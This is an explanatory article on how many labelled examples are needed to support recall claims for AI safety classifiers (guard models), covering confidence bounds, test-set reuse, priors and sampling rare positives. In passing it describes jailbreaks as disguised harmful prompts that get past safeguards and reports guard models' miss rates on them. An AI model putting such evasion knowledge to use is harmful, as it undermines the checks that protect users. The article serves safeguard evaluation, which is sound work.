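# Sample size and reuse of locked test sets for safety classifiers

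## Recall, test sets and confidence: what the claim says

A safety classifier is a program that sorts content into harmful and acceptable. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers, which engineers often call guard models. One may check each user's message before the chatbot answers, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. Approval of a guard model often rests on a claim such as "it catches at least 95% of harmful cases". The evidence is a measurement on a locked test set, a collection of labelled examples that developers must not use until the final measurement. How much the measurement proves depends on how many harmful examples the set contains, where they came from, and whether developers have already seen results from the same set, since they may have changed the model in response.

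A hypothetical chat service uses a guard model to flag user messages that request help with serious violence. The service receives 10 million messages a day, and 1 in 10,000 is a real request for such help, which makes 1,000 a day.

### Counting misses and false alarms

A positive is an example that truly belongs to the class the classifier must catch, here a message that asks for help with serious violence. Every other message is a negative. Deciding which messages belong requires a written policy, and policies differ. The model card of Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a guard model with downloadable weights, defines a category of violent crimes that includes terrorism, murder, kidnapping and cruelty to animals. A question about how to poison a neighbour's dog is a positive under that definition but would be a negative under a policy limited to people. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour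 of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives language models three policies, one of which treats content as safe if it only requests or describes harmful actions without usable guidance. Under that policy, nearly every positive in the running example would become a negative, since people who ask for help seldom supply the instructions themselves.

Suppose that on one day the guard model flags 950 of the 1,000 positives, along with 9,999 harmless messages.

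| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,999 | 10,949 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,051 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The 50 positives the model did not flag are misses, and the 9,999 negatives it flagged are false alarms. Four rates can be calculated from the counts.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of positives that the model flags | 950 / 1,000 = 0.95 |
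| False-positive rate | share of negatives that the model flags | 9,999 / 9,999,000 = 0.001 |
| Precision | share of flagged messages that are positive | 950 / 10,949 ≈ 0.087 |
| Prevalence | share of all messages that are positive | 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0001 |

Medical writers say sensitivity where this table has recall, and some benchmarks say detection rate.

The prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. OpenAI estimated in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, so about 5 in 10,000 would. That figure is for outputs, not users' requests, and harassment is probably more common than requests for help with killing someone.

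At such a prevalence, accuracy (the share of all messages the model sorts correctly) is nearly useless. Varoquaux points out in *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* that when 90% of examples belong to one class, a program that always predicts that class is 90% accurate. In the running example, a program that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, while the guard model in the table is only 99.90% accurate.

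Precision needs care for a related reason. It depends on the prevalence as well as on the classifier, a relation that Varoquaux writes out with Bayes' theorem:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The numbers in the table give a precision of 0.087. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the same model at the same settings would have a precision of 0.999. Recall does not depend on prevalence, so testers can measure it on a set where positives are far more common than in real traffic, as long as the positives are of the same kind.

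### Why the safety claim is about recall

A miss is a dangerous request that reaches the chatbot with no warning attached. The service has 50 misses a day at a recall of 0.95 and 10 at a recall of 0.99. This four-point gain in recall removes four-fifths of the misses, or 14,600 a year.

A low false alarm rate does not offer this protection. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, tested four dedicated guard models, and all four raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose language models did on average. Yet Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Some of those misses probably involve harms that the two models' documentation doesn't cover, which is a fair defence of the models, but an operator who had checked only the false alarms would still not have known about the misses.

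The service could achieve perfect recall by flagging every message, but it would then have to block or review 10 million messages a day. Some products come close to this. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guard systems, some of them on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. The system with the highest detection rate caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests that came in the same disguises.

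Many classifiers give each message a score and flag any message that scores at or above a threshold that the operator sets. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but raises more false alarms. In *ExpGuard* (2026), a test of moderation in finance, medicine and law, a guard model named Aegis-Guard-D caught 43.5% of the harmful prompts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones, and 75.4% when it allowed 5%. Because recall depends on the threshold, a recall claim has to name its threshold and its false-positive rate.

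In the running example, suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 0.95 to 0.99 and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. The service then catches 40 more dangerous requests a day but also raises about 90,000 more false alarms. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged message. A second automated check is a small burden, but an outright refusal would turn away about 90,000 more people who asked for nothing wrong.

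In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI stated that it put high recall first and accepted lower precision, and that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. One classifier, which identifies conversations about biology, had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737. Another, which looks for dangerous content within those conversations, had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 on a deliberately hard test set. Alongside these figures, the card gives no confidence limits or count of positives. It also omits the share of positives in the test sets, so readers cannot use the precision to work out the rate of false alarms in live traffic.

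### Training, development and test data

Developers divide their labelled examples into three sets according to what each may influence. The training set determines the model's weights. Developers use the development set, often called the validation set in machine learning, to choose which candidate model to keep, where to put the threshold and, if the classifier is a language model, how to word its instructions. The test set provides the figure that goes into the claim, and that figure may influence only the decision to accept or reject the finished model.

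The development set cannot supply that figure. If developers compare twenty candidates on it and keep the best, the winner is partly the best model and partly the luckiest, and its score includes the luck. Regulators meet the same problem in diagnostic software. Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, writing from the US Food and Drug Administration, warn that performance estimates from the data behind a model's development tend to come out too high. (They call the final test data "validation data", which is close to the opposite of the machine-learning habit, so it is worth checking which set a report means by the word.)

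Adjusting the threshold is the easiest way to turn a test set into a development set by mistake. If a team runs the test, sees a recall of 0.94 and lowers the threshold until recall reaches 0.95, it has tuned the threshold on the test set, and the 0.95 is no longer a test result.

### The claim in full

"It catches at least 95% of harmful cases" leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to check it. A complete version for the running example would be:

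> Among English-language messages that users send to the service, the guard model at a threshold of 0.70 has a recall of at least 0.95 for requests for help with serious violence, with 95% confidence. Its measured false-positive rate at that threshold is 0.1%.

The 0.95 is the minimum recall, and the 95% is the confidence level. The two quantities are unrelated and need not match, so a team could instead claim a recall of at least 0.90 with 99% confidence.

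People most often leave vague the population, which is the stream of cases that the claim covers. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69% on English text, at a false-positive rate of 11%, and an average recall of 43% over seven other languages, at a false-positive rate of 3%. The English figure is an equally weighted average over thirteen categories of harm, so recall on a single category, such as violent crimes, may differ. It also comes from checks on chatbot answers rather than on users' messages. The two recall figures are for different populations, and neither would justify a claim about the messages in the running example.

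A complete claim also needs a rule for cases where the classifier gives no verdict, for example because a message is too long or the system times out. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 positives, of which the guard model flags 940, passes 40 and returns no verdict on 20. Leaving out the 20 gives a recall of 0.959, and counting them as misses gives 0.940. Chen and colleagues recommend looking at the second, worst-case figure, because the cases a system rejects as unreadable may be the difficult ones. Waibl and colleagues leave out responses without a verdict, which is reasonable for comparing products but can overstate recall in a safety claim if the service lets such messages through.

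### What 95% confidence means

A test set is a small sample of the population, so a second draw of positives from the same traffic would give a slightly different recall for the same model. Suppose a test set holds 100 positives and the guard model flags 98 of them. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 93% to just over 99%. An observed recall of 98% on a sample this small is therefore compatible with a true recall below 95%.

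To test a claim that recall is "at least" some minimum, testers need only a lower bound, which is roughly the smallest true recall that is plausible given the test result. The model passes if this bound reaches the minimum. Chen and colleagues describe the same kind of rule for medical devices, where a study's success can depend on how a confidence limit compares with a performance goal that the team set beforehand. The bound depends on the number of positives and the number of misses.

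The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the individual model. If testers repeatedly drew fresh test sets and computed the bound the same way, the bound would be at or below the true recall in at least 95% of the tests. So a model whose true recall is below the minimum has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The 95% confidence means that a model with a true recall below 0.95 has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that an approved model has a recall of 0.95 or more. Suppose 100 guard models each have a true recall of 0.94, and each is tested once on its own fresh test set. On average no more than five pass, and the claim is false for every one that does. If all 100 had a true recall of 0.95 or more, the claim would be true for every one that passed. The probability that a particular approved model is good enough therefore depends on how good the candidates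 tend to be, which the test result does not show. Bayesian methods can give this probability, as a credible interval, but they first need an assumption about the candidates. Writers often conflate this probability with confidence, and Varoquaux admits in a footnote that his slides do so.

### The two conditions

The 5% limit on wrong approvals holds only if the positives in the test set are independent draws from the population in the claim and the developers finalized the model without knowledge of those positives.

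Independence means that each positive adds its own information, so a hundred rewordings of one message do not count as a hundred draws. Drawing from the population is harder in practice, because most test sets come from somewhere else. For most harm categories, BELLS-O uses 30 prompts written by hand, 40 taken from existing datasets and 30 generated by a language model. It includes only clearly harmful or clearly harmless prompts, which suits a comparison between products, but real users also send plenty of borderline messages. The best detection rate on these prompts, 94.9% for the guard model Qwen3Guard, may therefore be higher than it would be on real users' messages.

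The generated prompts also appear to have inflated one classifier's score. A small model from the company Mistral scored about 97% in the first run, well ahead of the rest, but a modified Mistral model had generated the prompts. After Waibl and colleagues had another model paraphrase them, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They concluded that the classifier had been detecting traces of the related model's style. A three-point difference could determine whether a model meets a minimum recall of 0.95.

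Test sets can also be harder than the population. For the second biology classifier in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI built the test set partly from jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The earlier version's recall on those examples is zero by construction, whatever its recall on ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its difficult benchmarks for chatbot behaviour do not represent average production traffic. A hard test set is useful for finding weaknesses, but testers cannot use it to state what share of positives a guard model catches in a day's messages. They also cannot assume that the true share is higher just because the examples were difficult.

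Chen and colleagues list two precautions for the condition about knowledge. Developers should have no access to the test data, and they should freeze the algorithm before anyone collects or unmasks those data. Chen and colleagues also warn against a test set that resembles the training data too closely, as happens when a team splits one database at random. In the running example, a random split of one month's messages could put the same user's requests in both halves, and messages from a later month would be a stricter test.

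The condition about knowledge is fairly easy to meet the first time a new guard model is tested. It becomes harder to meet if the model fails. Developers who learn that recall was 0.93, or who read the missed messages, then know something about the positives in the test set, and the next version they build may depend on that knowledge.

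## How many positive examples a recall claim needs

Suppose the guard model in the running example is finished, and its developers have never seen the test set. The testers want to claim with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 0.95. The number of positives they need depends on the minimum recall, the confidence level and the number of misses they will accept. It doesn't depend on the number of negatives or the volume of traffic. All the calculations below assume that the positives are drawn independently from the population the claim covers.

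### A test that allows no misses

A model with true recall r has probability r^n of catching all n positives in a random, independent sample. At a recall of 0.95, that probability is about 60% for 10 positives, 21% for 30 and 4.8% for 59.

This gives the simplest possible test, in which the testers approve the model only if it catches every positive. They first choose an error probability α, which is the largest chance they will tolerate that a model below the minimum recall passes. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. They then need enough positives that r^n is no larger than α, where r is now the minimum recall. A model with a lower recall has an even smaller chance of a perfect score, so the limit holds for every model below the minimum. Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that ln(r) is negative, gives

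n ≥ ln(α) / ln(r)

For a minimum of 0.95 the right-hand side is 58.4, so the test needs 59 positives.

| Minimum recall | Positives needed, 95% confidence | Positives needed, 99% confidence | 3 / (1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 44 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 459 | 300 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3,000 |

The last column uses a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. When the miss rate m = 1 − r is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m. Since ln(0.05) is about −2.996, the formula becomes roughly n = 3/m. Conversely, if a model misses none of n positives, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 300 positives therefore supports a miss rate of at most 1%. Both approximations slightly overestimate n, so the shortcut never gives too few positives.

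In the running example, a perfect score on 59 positives is consistent with up to 50 misses a day, and a perfect score on 299 is consistent with up to 10. To lower that limit to one miss a day, the testers would need a perfect score on nearly 3,000 positives.

### Allowing some misses

A single miss fails the model on the 59-positive test, which is harsh, since nobody expects a perfect classifier. Testers can allow misses if they collect more positives. The chance that a model with recall r misses exactly i of n positives is

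C(n, i) × (1 − r)^i × r^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i positives the model misses. To find the chance of passing a test that allows k misses, add up this expression for every i from 0 to k. The test is valid if the total, with r set to the minimum recall, is no larger than α.

With one allowed miss and a minimum recall of 0.95, the smallest valid test has 93 positives. On that test, a model with a recall of exactly 0.95 has a 0.85% chance of no misses and a 4.15% chance of one, for a total of just under 5%. The same calculation gives the other sizes.

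| Misses allowed | Minimum 0.90 | Minimum 0.95 | Minimum 0.99 | Minimum 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 |
| 10 | 167 | 336 | 1,693 | 16,959 |

Measured recall must always exceed the claimed minimum, but the margin needed shrinks as the number of positive examples grows. To support the 0.95 claim, a model needs a measured recall of 98.9% with 93 positives, 97.0% with 336, and 96.2% with 1,000, where it may miss 38.

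The same sum gives a lower bound for any result. Testers enter the number of misses they saw and find the value of r at which the total equals α. This is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound after the statisticians who published it in 1934. With no misses, it is α^(1/n). In general, it is the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters n − k and k + 1, which most statistical software can calculate. For a model that catches 950 of 1,000 positives, the bound is 0.937, so the result supports a recall claim of 0.93 but not 0.95.

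Testers have to choose the number of positives and the allowed misses before they run the test. Suppose they plan for 59 positives and no misses, see one miss, and decide to collect another 34 so that they can use the 93-positive row. A model with a recall of 0.95 can now pass either by catching all of the first 59 or by missing one of them and catching all of the next 34. Its total chance of passing is 7.5%, which is above the 5% limit. A two-stage plan is legitimate, but it needs stricter limits at each stage.

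Yang and Wang (2026), in *SafeRestore*, use exact bounds in this way as a gate for factory inspection software. Their system sharpens or smooths a photograph before a detector looks for defects, and this processing can hide a defect. They fix the processing rules first and then count failures on a separate sample. For the risk of losing a defect, they count only photographs that contain one, because adding clean photographs would lower the failure rate without any change in the software. If a sample has no suitable photographs, the system fails the gate instead of being given a failure rate of zero. One of the two public datasets they tried had too few defective photographs for their target.

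Yang and Wang also limit the risk of false detections, and they divide the error probability between the two limits. Guard-model testers can do the same if they want 95% confidence that a minimum recall and a maximum false-positive rate both hold. Each of the two claims gets an error probability of 0.025, so the zero-miss test for a recall of 0.95 needs 72 positives instead of 59.

### The chance that a good model passes

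The sizes in the table are large enough to support a claim, but a good model can still often fail the test. A model with a true recall of 0.99, well above a minimum of 0.95, has only a 55% chance (0.99^59) of catching all 59 positives, so testers would reject it nearly half the time.

The probability that a model of a given quality passes is the power of the test. To calculate it, use the same sum as before, but replace the minimum recall with the model's true recall, ρ:

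power = sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × (1 − ρ)^i × ρ^(n − i)

Three tests of a minimum recall of 0.95 have these chances of success:

| Positives | Misses allowed | True recall 0.97 | True recall 0.98 | True recall 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% | 30% | 55% |
| 124 | 2 | 28% | 55% | 87% |
| 336 | 10 | 57% | 92% | 99.9% |

More positives help only when they increase the number of misses the test allows. With 92 positives, the test still allows no misses, and a model with a recall of 0.99 has a 40% chance of passing, which is lower than with 59. With 93, the test allows one miss and the chance rises to 76%. It therefore makes sense to use one of the sizes in the earlier table rather than a round number.

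A lower minimum recall doesn't necessarily mean a small test. If the minimum is 0.90 and a model's true recall is 0.95, the zero-miss test needs 29 positives, but the model has only a 23% chance of passing it. With 46 positives and one allowed miss, the chance is 32%. The smallest test that gives the model at least an 80% chance has 179 positives, about six times as many as the zero-miss test, and allows 11 misses. For at least a 90% chance, the test needs 239 positives, about eight times as many, and allows 16 misses.

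For a first estimate, planners can use a formula based on the normal distribution:

n ≈ (1.645 × √(r(1 − r)) + 0.842 × √(ρ(1 − ρ)))² / (ρ − r)²

The constant 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to 80% power. In the case above, the formula gives 183 positives, close to the exact 179. The gap between the true recall and the minimum is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of positives needed. For a minimum of 0.95 and 80% power, the test needs 124 positives if the model's true recall is 0.99, about 600 if it is 0.97, and about 2,700 if it is 0.96.

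Planners don't know the true recall before the test. They can start from the recall on the development set, but they should plan for a lower figure. Otherwise, a good model may fail the test, and its developers will want to try again on the same positives.

Some teams plan for a narrow interval without setting a minimum recall to pass. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* for scanners, which are language models that read records of AI agents taking a test and look for faults in the test. The team aimed for about 100 confirmed faults. If a scanner caught 85 of 100, the lower bound for its recall would be 0.778, which is precise enough to be useful but well below 0.85. If one record in ten contained a fault, people would have to read about 1,000 records to find 100 faults.

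Collecting enough positives is often harder than calculating how many are needed. To save effort, the team reviewed a larger share of the records that a scanner had flagged than of the others, and corrected the results for the uneven sampling. It still found only 62, 20, 19 and 10 faults of the four types it was studying. For the type with 10, one scanner had an estimated recall of 0.74, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.00, which is consistent with the scanner missing more than half of these faults or none of them.

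### Choosing an interval near 100% recall

The formula most people learn first for a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal distribution. For recall, the one-sided version is

lower bound = p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured recall. This normal approximation breaks down near 100%. If a model misses nothing, p is 1, the square root is zero and the lower bound is 1.000. A perfect score on three positives would seem to prove a perfect classifier.

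Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often such intervals contain the true score, using simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true score 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. If a test has no misses, its bootstrap samples have none either, so the interval has zero width. Mohl and colleagues report an interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for a scanner that caught all 10 faults of one type in the development data, but the exact lower bound for 10 out of 10 is 0.74.

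Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The normal approximation calculates the random error as if the measured recall were the true one. Wilson's method tries each possible true recall in turn, calculates the random error at that value, and keeps the values that are compatible with the result. With z = 1.645, the one-sided lower bound is

(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

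The three methods give noticeably different answers on small tests.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 of 59 caught | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.950 |
| 98 of 100 caught | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.938 |
| 326 of 336 caught | 0.955 | 0.951 | 0.950 |

The second row is the most dangerous for a safety claim, because the normal approximation supports a recall of at least 0.95 and the other two methods do not. On a test of 100 positives, the normal formula lets a model pass with up to two misses. A model with a true recall of 0.95 misses two or fewer 11.8% of the time, which is more than twice the nominal error rate of 5%.

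The choice between the Wilson and exact intervals is closer. Bowyer and colleagues describe the exact interval as too wide in practice, and their preference for Wilson seems sensible for reporting a benchmark score. Wilson is less suitable for approving a safety classifier. Its one-sided lower bound reaches 0.95 after 52 positives with no misses, but a model with a true recall of 0.95 has a 6.9% chance of a perfect score on 52. Wilson's coverage is good on average across possible true scores, whereas an approval test needs its error rate to hold at one particular value, the minimum recall. The exact bound guarantees that and needs seven more positives in this case.

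Software can introduce another small error. The example code from Bowyer and colleagues, like most standard functions, returns a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. Testers who want a one-sided 95% bound can use the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval.

### How many positives stand behind published results

A recall figure is difficult to interpret without the number of positive examples used to measure it. OpenAI reported a recall of 0.960 for a GPT-5 biology classifier but did not give that number. If the test set held 100 positives, the exact one-sided 95% lower confidence bound would be 0.911. With 10,000 positives, it would be 0.957.

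Other publications give enough information to calculate a bound. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests to systems that generate video with sound, reports recall for eight existing models and for PerceptGuard, a guard model built by the benchmark's creators. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that looks for fraud, bullying and similar harms in messages. A company engaged by the vendor paid for the audit. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages, and the bounds are one-sided with 95% confidence.

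| Classifier and type of input | Positives caught | Measured recall | Exact lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptGuard, text with image and audio | 450 of 475 | 0.947 | 0.927 |
| PerceptGuard, image with audio | 1,448 of 1,500 | 0.965 | 0.957 |
| SingGuard, text with image | 1,781 of 1,849 | 0.963 | 0.955 |
| Tuteliq Detect, recruitment of money mules, English | 112 of 119 | 0.941 | 0.892 |
| Tuteliq Detect, mixed Ukrainian and English | 42 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.931 |

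Only the two results with more than a thousand positives support a minimum recall of 0.95. Both are favourable choices from a large table. A claim based on them would have to name the exact type of input, because SingGuard caught 96% of harmful requests that combined text with an image but only 46% of those that combined an image with audio. The requests also come from a benchmark rather than a real service's traffic. On the positive side, *Multi2AV-Safety* gives a guard model no credit for a request it skips or fails to process.

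The money-mule result is the highest English recall among the six categories in the audit. Its 119 positives are twice what the zero-miss test requires to support a minimum recall of 0.95, but with seven misses they don't support even 0.90. The perfect score in the last row does support 0.90, although it comes from only 42 messages. Tuzhykov reports a two-sided Wilson interval of 91.6% to 100% for that group, while the normal approximation would give an interval of zero width.

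Even a large sample can't support a recall claim if the measured recall is too close to the required minimum. Tuteliq Detect flagged 774 of 814 messages written from the offender's point of view, a recall of 95.1%. The lower confidence bound is about 94%, so 814 positives are too few to show that true recall is at least 95%.

This difficulty is greater in small categories. In *SalamahBench* (2026), which tests the safety of Arabic language models, the guard model Qwen3Guard had a recall of 89.0% on unsafe answers overall and above 80% in every category. But in four categories, including violent crimes and child sexual exploitation, the lower bounds of the confidence intervals were between 67% and 73%, so an operator who needed at least 80% in each category could not rely on those results.

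Most current test sets are too small to show that recall is above a very high minimum. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a guard model, has a large test set for this field, with 2,568 harmful prompts. Even if it caught every one, the lower bound on recall would be 0.9988, just short of 0.999.

Many guard-model papers don't give recall for their main results. *GLiGuard* (2026) and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) both use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An F1 of 0.90 could mean a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 1.00, or the reverse. F1 is convenient for ranking models, but readers can't work out a lower bound for recall from it, however many positives the benchmark contains.

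### Using evidence from before the test

The tests so far use no prior knowledge of the model. If the testers have seen earlier versions do well, a Bayesian calculation lets them count that evidence. They start with a prior, which describes how probable they consider different values of recall, and update it with the test results. This gives them the probability that recall is at least 0.95.

Bowyer and colleagues offer the simplest version, a prior in which every recall value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n positives without a miss, the 5th percentile of the updated distribution is 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). It reaches 0.95 at 58 positives, one fewer than the number needed without the prior.

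A more informative prior can save far more examples, but a complete probability distribution is difficult to justify. Salako and Muhammad (2026) instead use conservative Bayesian inference in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the software meets a demanding target, and the method finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable answer. Their calculation covers all of a classifier's errors together, but it also works for recall if the test set contains only positives, because every error is then a miss.

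Suppose an assessor has confidence a that the guard model's recall is at least a target ρ, and wants to show that it is at least a lower minimum r. In the worst case, all the favourable probability is on a recall of exactly ρ and all the rest is on a recall just below r, because these are the two values that a perfect score separates least well. After n positives without a miss, the probability that recall is at least r is then

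a × ρ^n / (a × ρ^n + (1 − a) × r^n)

For 95% probability, the assessor needs n ≥ ln(19(1 − a)/a) / ln(ρ/r) positives, where a is the prior confidence, ρ is the target recall and r is the minimum recall. With ρ = 0.99 and r = 0.95, the required number falls quickly as a grows.

| Prior confidence that recall is at least 0.99 | Positives needed without a miss | Chance that a model just below 0.95 passes |
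|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 38 | 14% |
| 90% | 19 | 38% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

An assessor with 90% prior confidence needs only 19 positive examples, but one with 50% needs more than the 59 required by the ordinary test. This is because the method uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with the assessor's stated confidence.

A single miss can eliminate the savings. If the assessor hasn't ruled out a perfect classifier, all of the favourable probability might have been on a recall of exactly 1. A miss rules out that recall, so the worst-case probability falls to zero permanently. Salako and Muhammad show the same effect with false alarms and misses, and avoid it by having the assessor set a minimum rate for each kind of error, based on what comparable classifiers have achieved. For the guard model, the assessor might say that no such system has a miss rate below 0.1%. With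 90% prior confidence and one miss, the test then needs 94 positives, one more than the ordinary test that allows one miss.

The main objection is that most of the confidence in the claim comes from the prior. A model just below the minimum recall has a 38% chance of catching 19 positives in a row (last column of the table), so passing the test is weak evidence. At 95% prior confidence, the assessor needs no test. Supporters of the method can reply that ignoring good evidence is wasteful and that others can at least inspect a written prior. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing the prior on test results, engineering records and experience with similar systems. They also recommend interviewing experts formally and checking how much the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors.

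That defence is stronger when the evidence comes from people who didn't build the model. For a guard model, much of that evidence would probably come from development-set results, which tend to be too high, or from the developers' opinion of their work. A regulator who doubts those sources has no reason to accept the 19-positive test. A team that uses a prior should therefore publish its prior confidence, the number of positives and the number of misses separately. A reader who rejects the prior can then still calculate the exact bound, which is 0.854 for 19 positives without a miss.

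## Finding enough positives when they are rare

Testing for a minimum recall of 0.99 with no misses allowed requires 299 positives. If 1 message in 1,000 is positive, labeling about 299,000 random messages gives testers about an even chance of finding that many, and a 95% chance takes about 328,000 messages. At the running example's prevalence of 1 in 10,000, both message counts are ten times larger.

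At 30 seconds a message, 299,000 labels take about 2,500 hours. *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues, 2013) studies classifiers that find documents for lawsuits, where the labeller may be an attorney who bills $400 to $800 an hour or more. At those rates, the labels would cost $1 million to $2 million. But positives are usually easier to find in legal searches. The topics in the paper's experiments had prevalences between 3.1% and 47.4%, and at 3.1%, finding 299 positives takes fewer than 10,000 documents.

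Training and test labels often come from the same budget. Bagdouri and colleagues propose that developers finish the classifier before testers choose the size of the test set, because a better classifier can pass with fewer examples. Labeling more training examples can therefore reduce the total number of labels needed. But it is hard to know how good the classifier is before the test. One rule in their experiments stopped training as soon as the predicted total fit within a budget of 10,000 labels. Classifiers that reached the test under this rule passed 79% of the time, instead of the planned 93%, because the first estimate of classifier quality that met the budget tended to be too high.

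The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) argues that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall. But it warns that estimating recall from a plain random sample could cost so much that it would interfere disproportionately with a platform's right to conduct business.

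### Looking among the unflagged messages

Labeling only the messages that the classifier flags saves money, but it doesn't measure recall. In the running example, readers would label 10,949 messages a day instead of 10 million. They would find 950 positives and know the classifier's precision exactly. But they would find the same 950 positives whether the classifier had missed 50 others (a recall of 0.95) or 950 others (a recall of 0.50).

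Many services collect labels in roughly this way without planning to. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that either passes an item or sends it to a human reviewer as possibly low-quality. Reviewers label the items they receive, but most labels for passed items come from occasional audits. Treating all these labels as one random sample would undercount misses and overestimate recall.

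Positives can be common among items excluded for borderline classifier scores. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) surveyed security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend AI agents. Its count of flawed skills excluded any skill with a classifier score between 0.4 and 0.6. Reviewers read 50 of the excluded skills and found real vulnerabilities in 22.

To estimate recall, testers need a random sample from each side of the threshold. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, sets out the calculation for document searches. Multiply the share of positives in each sample by the size of the group it came from, which gives an estimated number of flagged positives, F, and an estimated number of misses, M. Then

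recall ≈ F / (F + M)

This estimate can be badly wrong when the second sample is small. Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of a million items. Reviewers read all 2,000 and confirm 1,000 positives. They also read 3,000 of the 998,000 unflagged items and find none. The formula gives a recall of 1. But by the rule of three, finding no positives in 3,000 items is consistent with a rate of up to 1 in 1,000, so the classifier may have missed about 1,000 positives, which puts the lower bound for recall at about 50%.

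Webber points out that people who evaluate their own system have a perverse incentive to use small samples, which are less likely to contain a miss. In one of his examples, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents among 2,000 and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the other 100,000, so its true recall is 0.25. If reviewers sample 100 documents from each group, the average estimate is 0.31. Nearly 5% of the time, the sample of unretrieved documents contains no relevant ones and the estimate is 1. Real evaluations can be almost as uncertain. For one team in a 2009 legal search exercise, estimated recall was 0.778, and the 95% interval from the method Webber recommends runs from 0.451 to 0.928. The normal approximation gives an upper limit of 1.07, but recall cannot exceed 1.

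To support a minimum recall of 0.95 in the million-item example, the reviewers would have to show that the classifier missed no more than 52 positives. To do that, they would have to review about 55,000 randomly chosen unflagged items and find no positives. A classifier with a true recall of 0.99 would have about 10 misses among the unflagged items, and the chance that none of them appears in the sample is only 57%. Reviewing 55,000 items is also nearly as much work as reviewing the 59,000 random items that would yield 59 positives for the ordinary zero-miss test. Separating flagged from unflagged items saves little work because misses are still rare among the unflagged items.

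*SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2027) gives an exact bound of this kind for a system that searches documents with a language model. For a given prevalence, the initial sample does not grow with the size of the collection, but it grows quickly as positives become rarer or the required recall approaches 1. In the million-item example, a minimum recall of 0.99 requires a sample of about 238,000 unflagged items with no positives.

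If the bound falls short of the target, the system labels every item in one group of unflagged documents, adds any positives to the results and recalculates the bound. It repeats this until the bound reaches the target. The procedure is valid because the system fixes the order of the groups before it samples anything and divides the error probability among all the points where it might stop. Without these precautions, collecting more data after a disappointing test would be invalid. A language model does the labelling, so labelling an entire group costs less than it would with human readers.

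### Sampling by score

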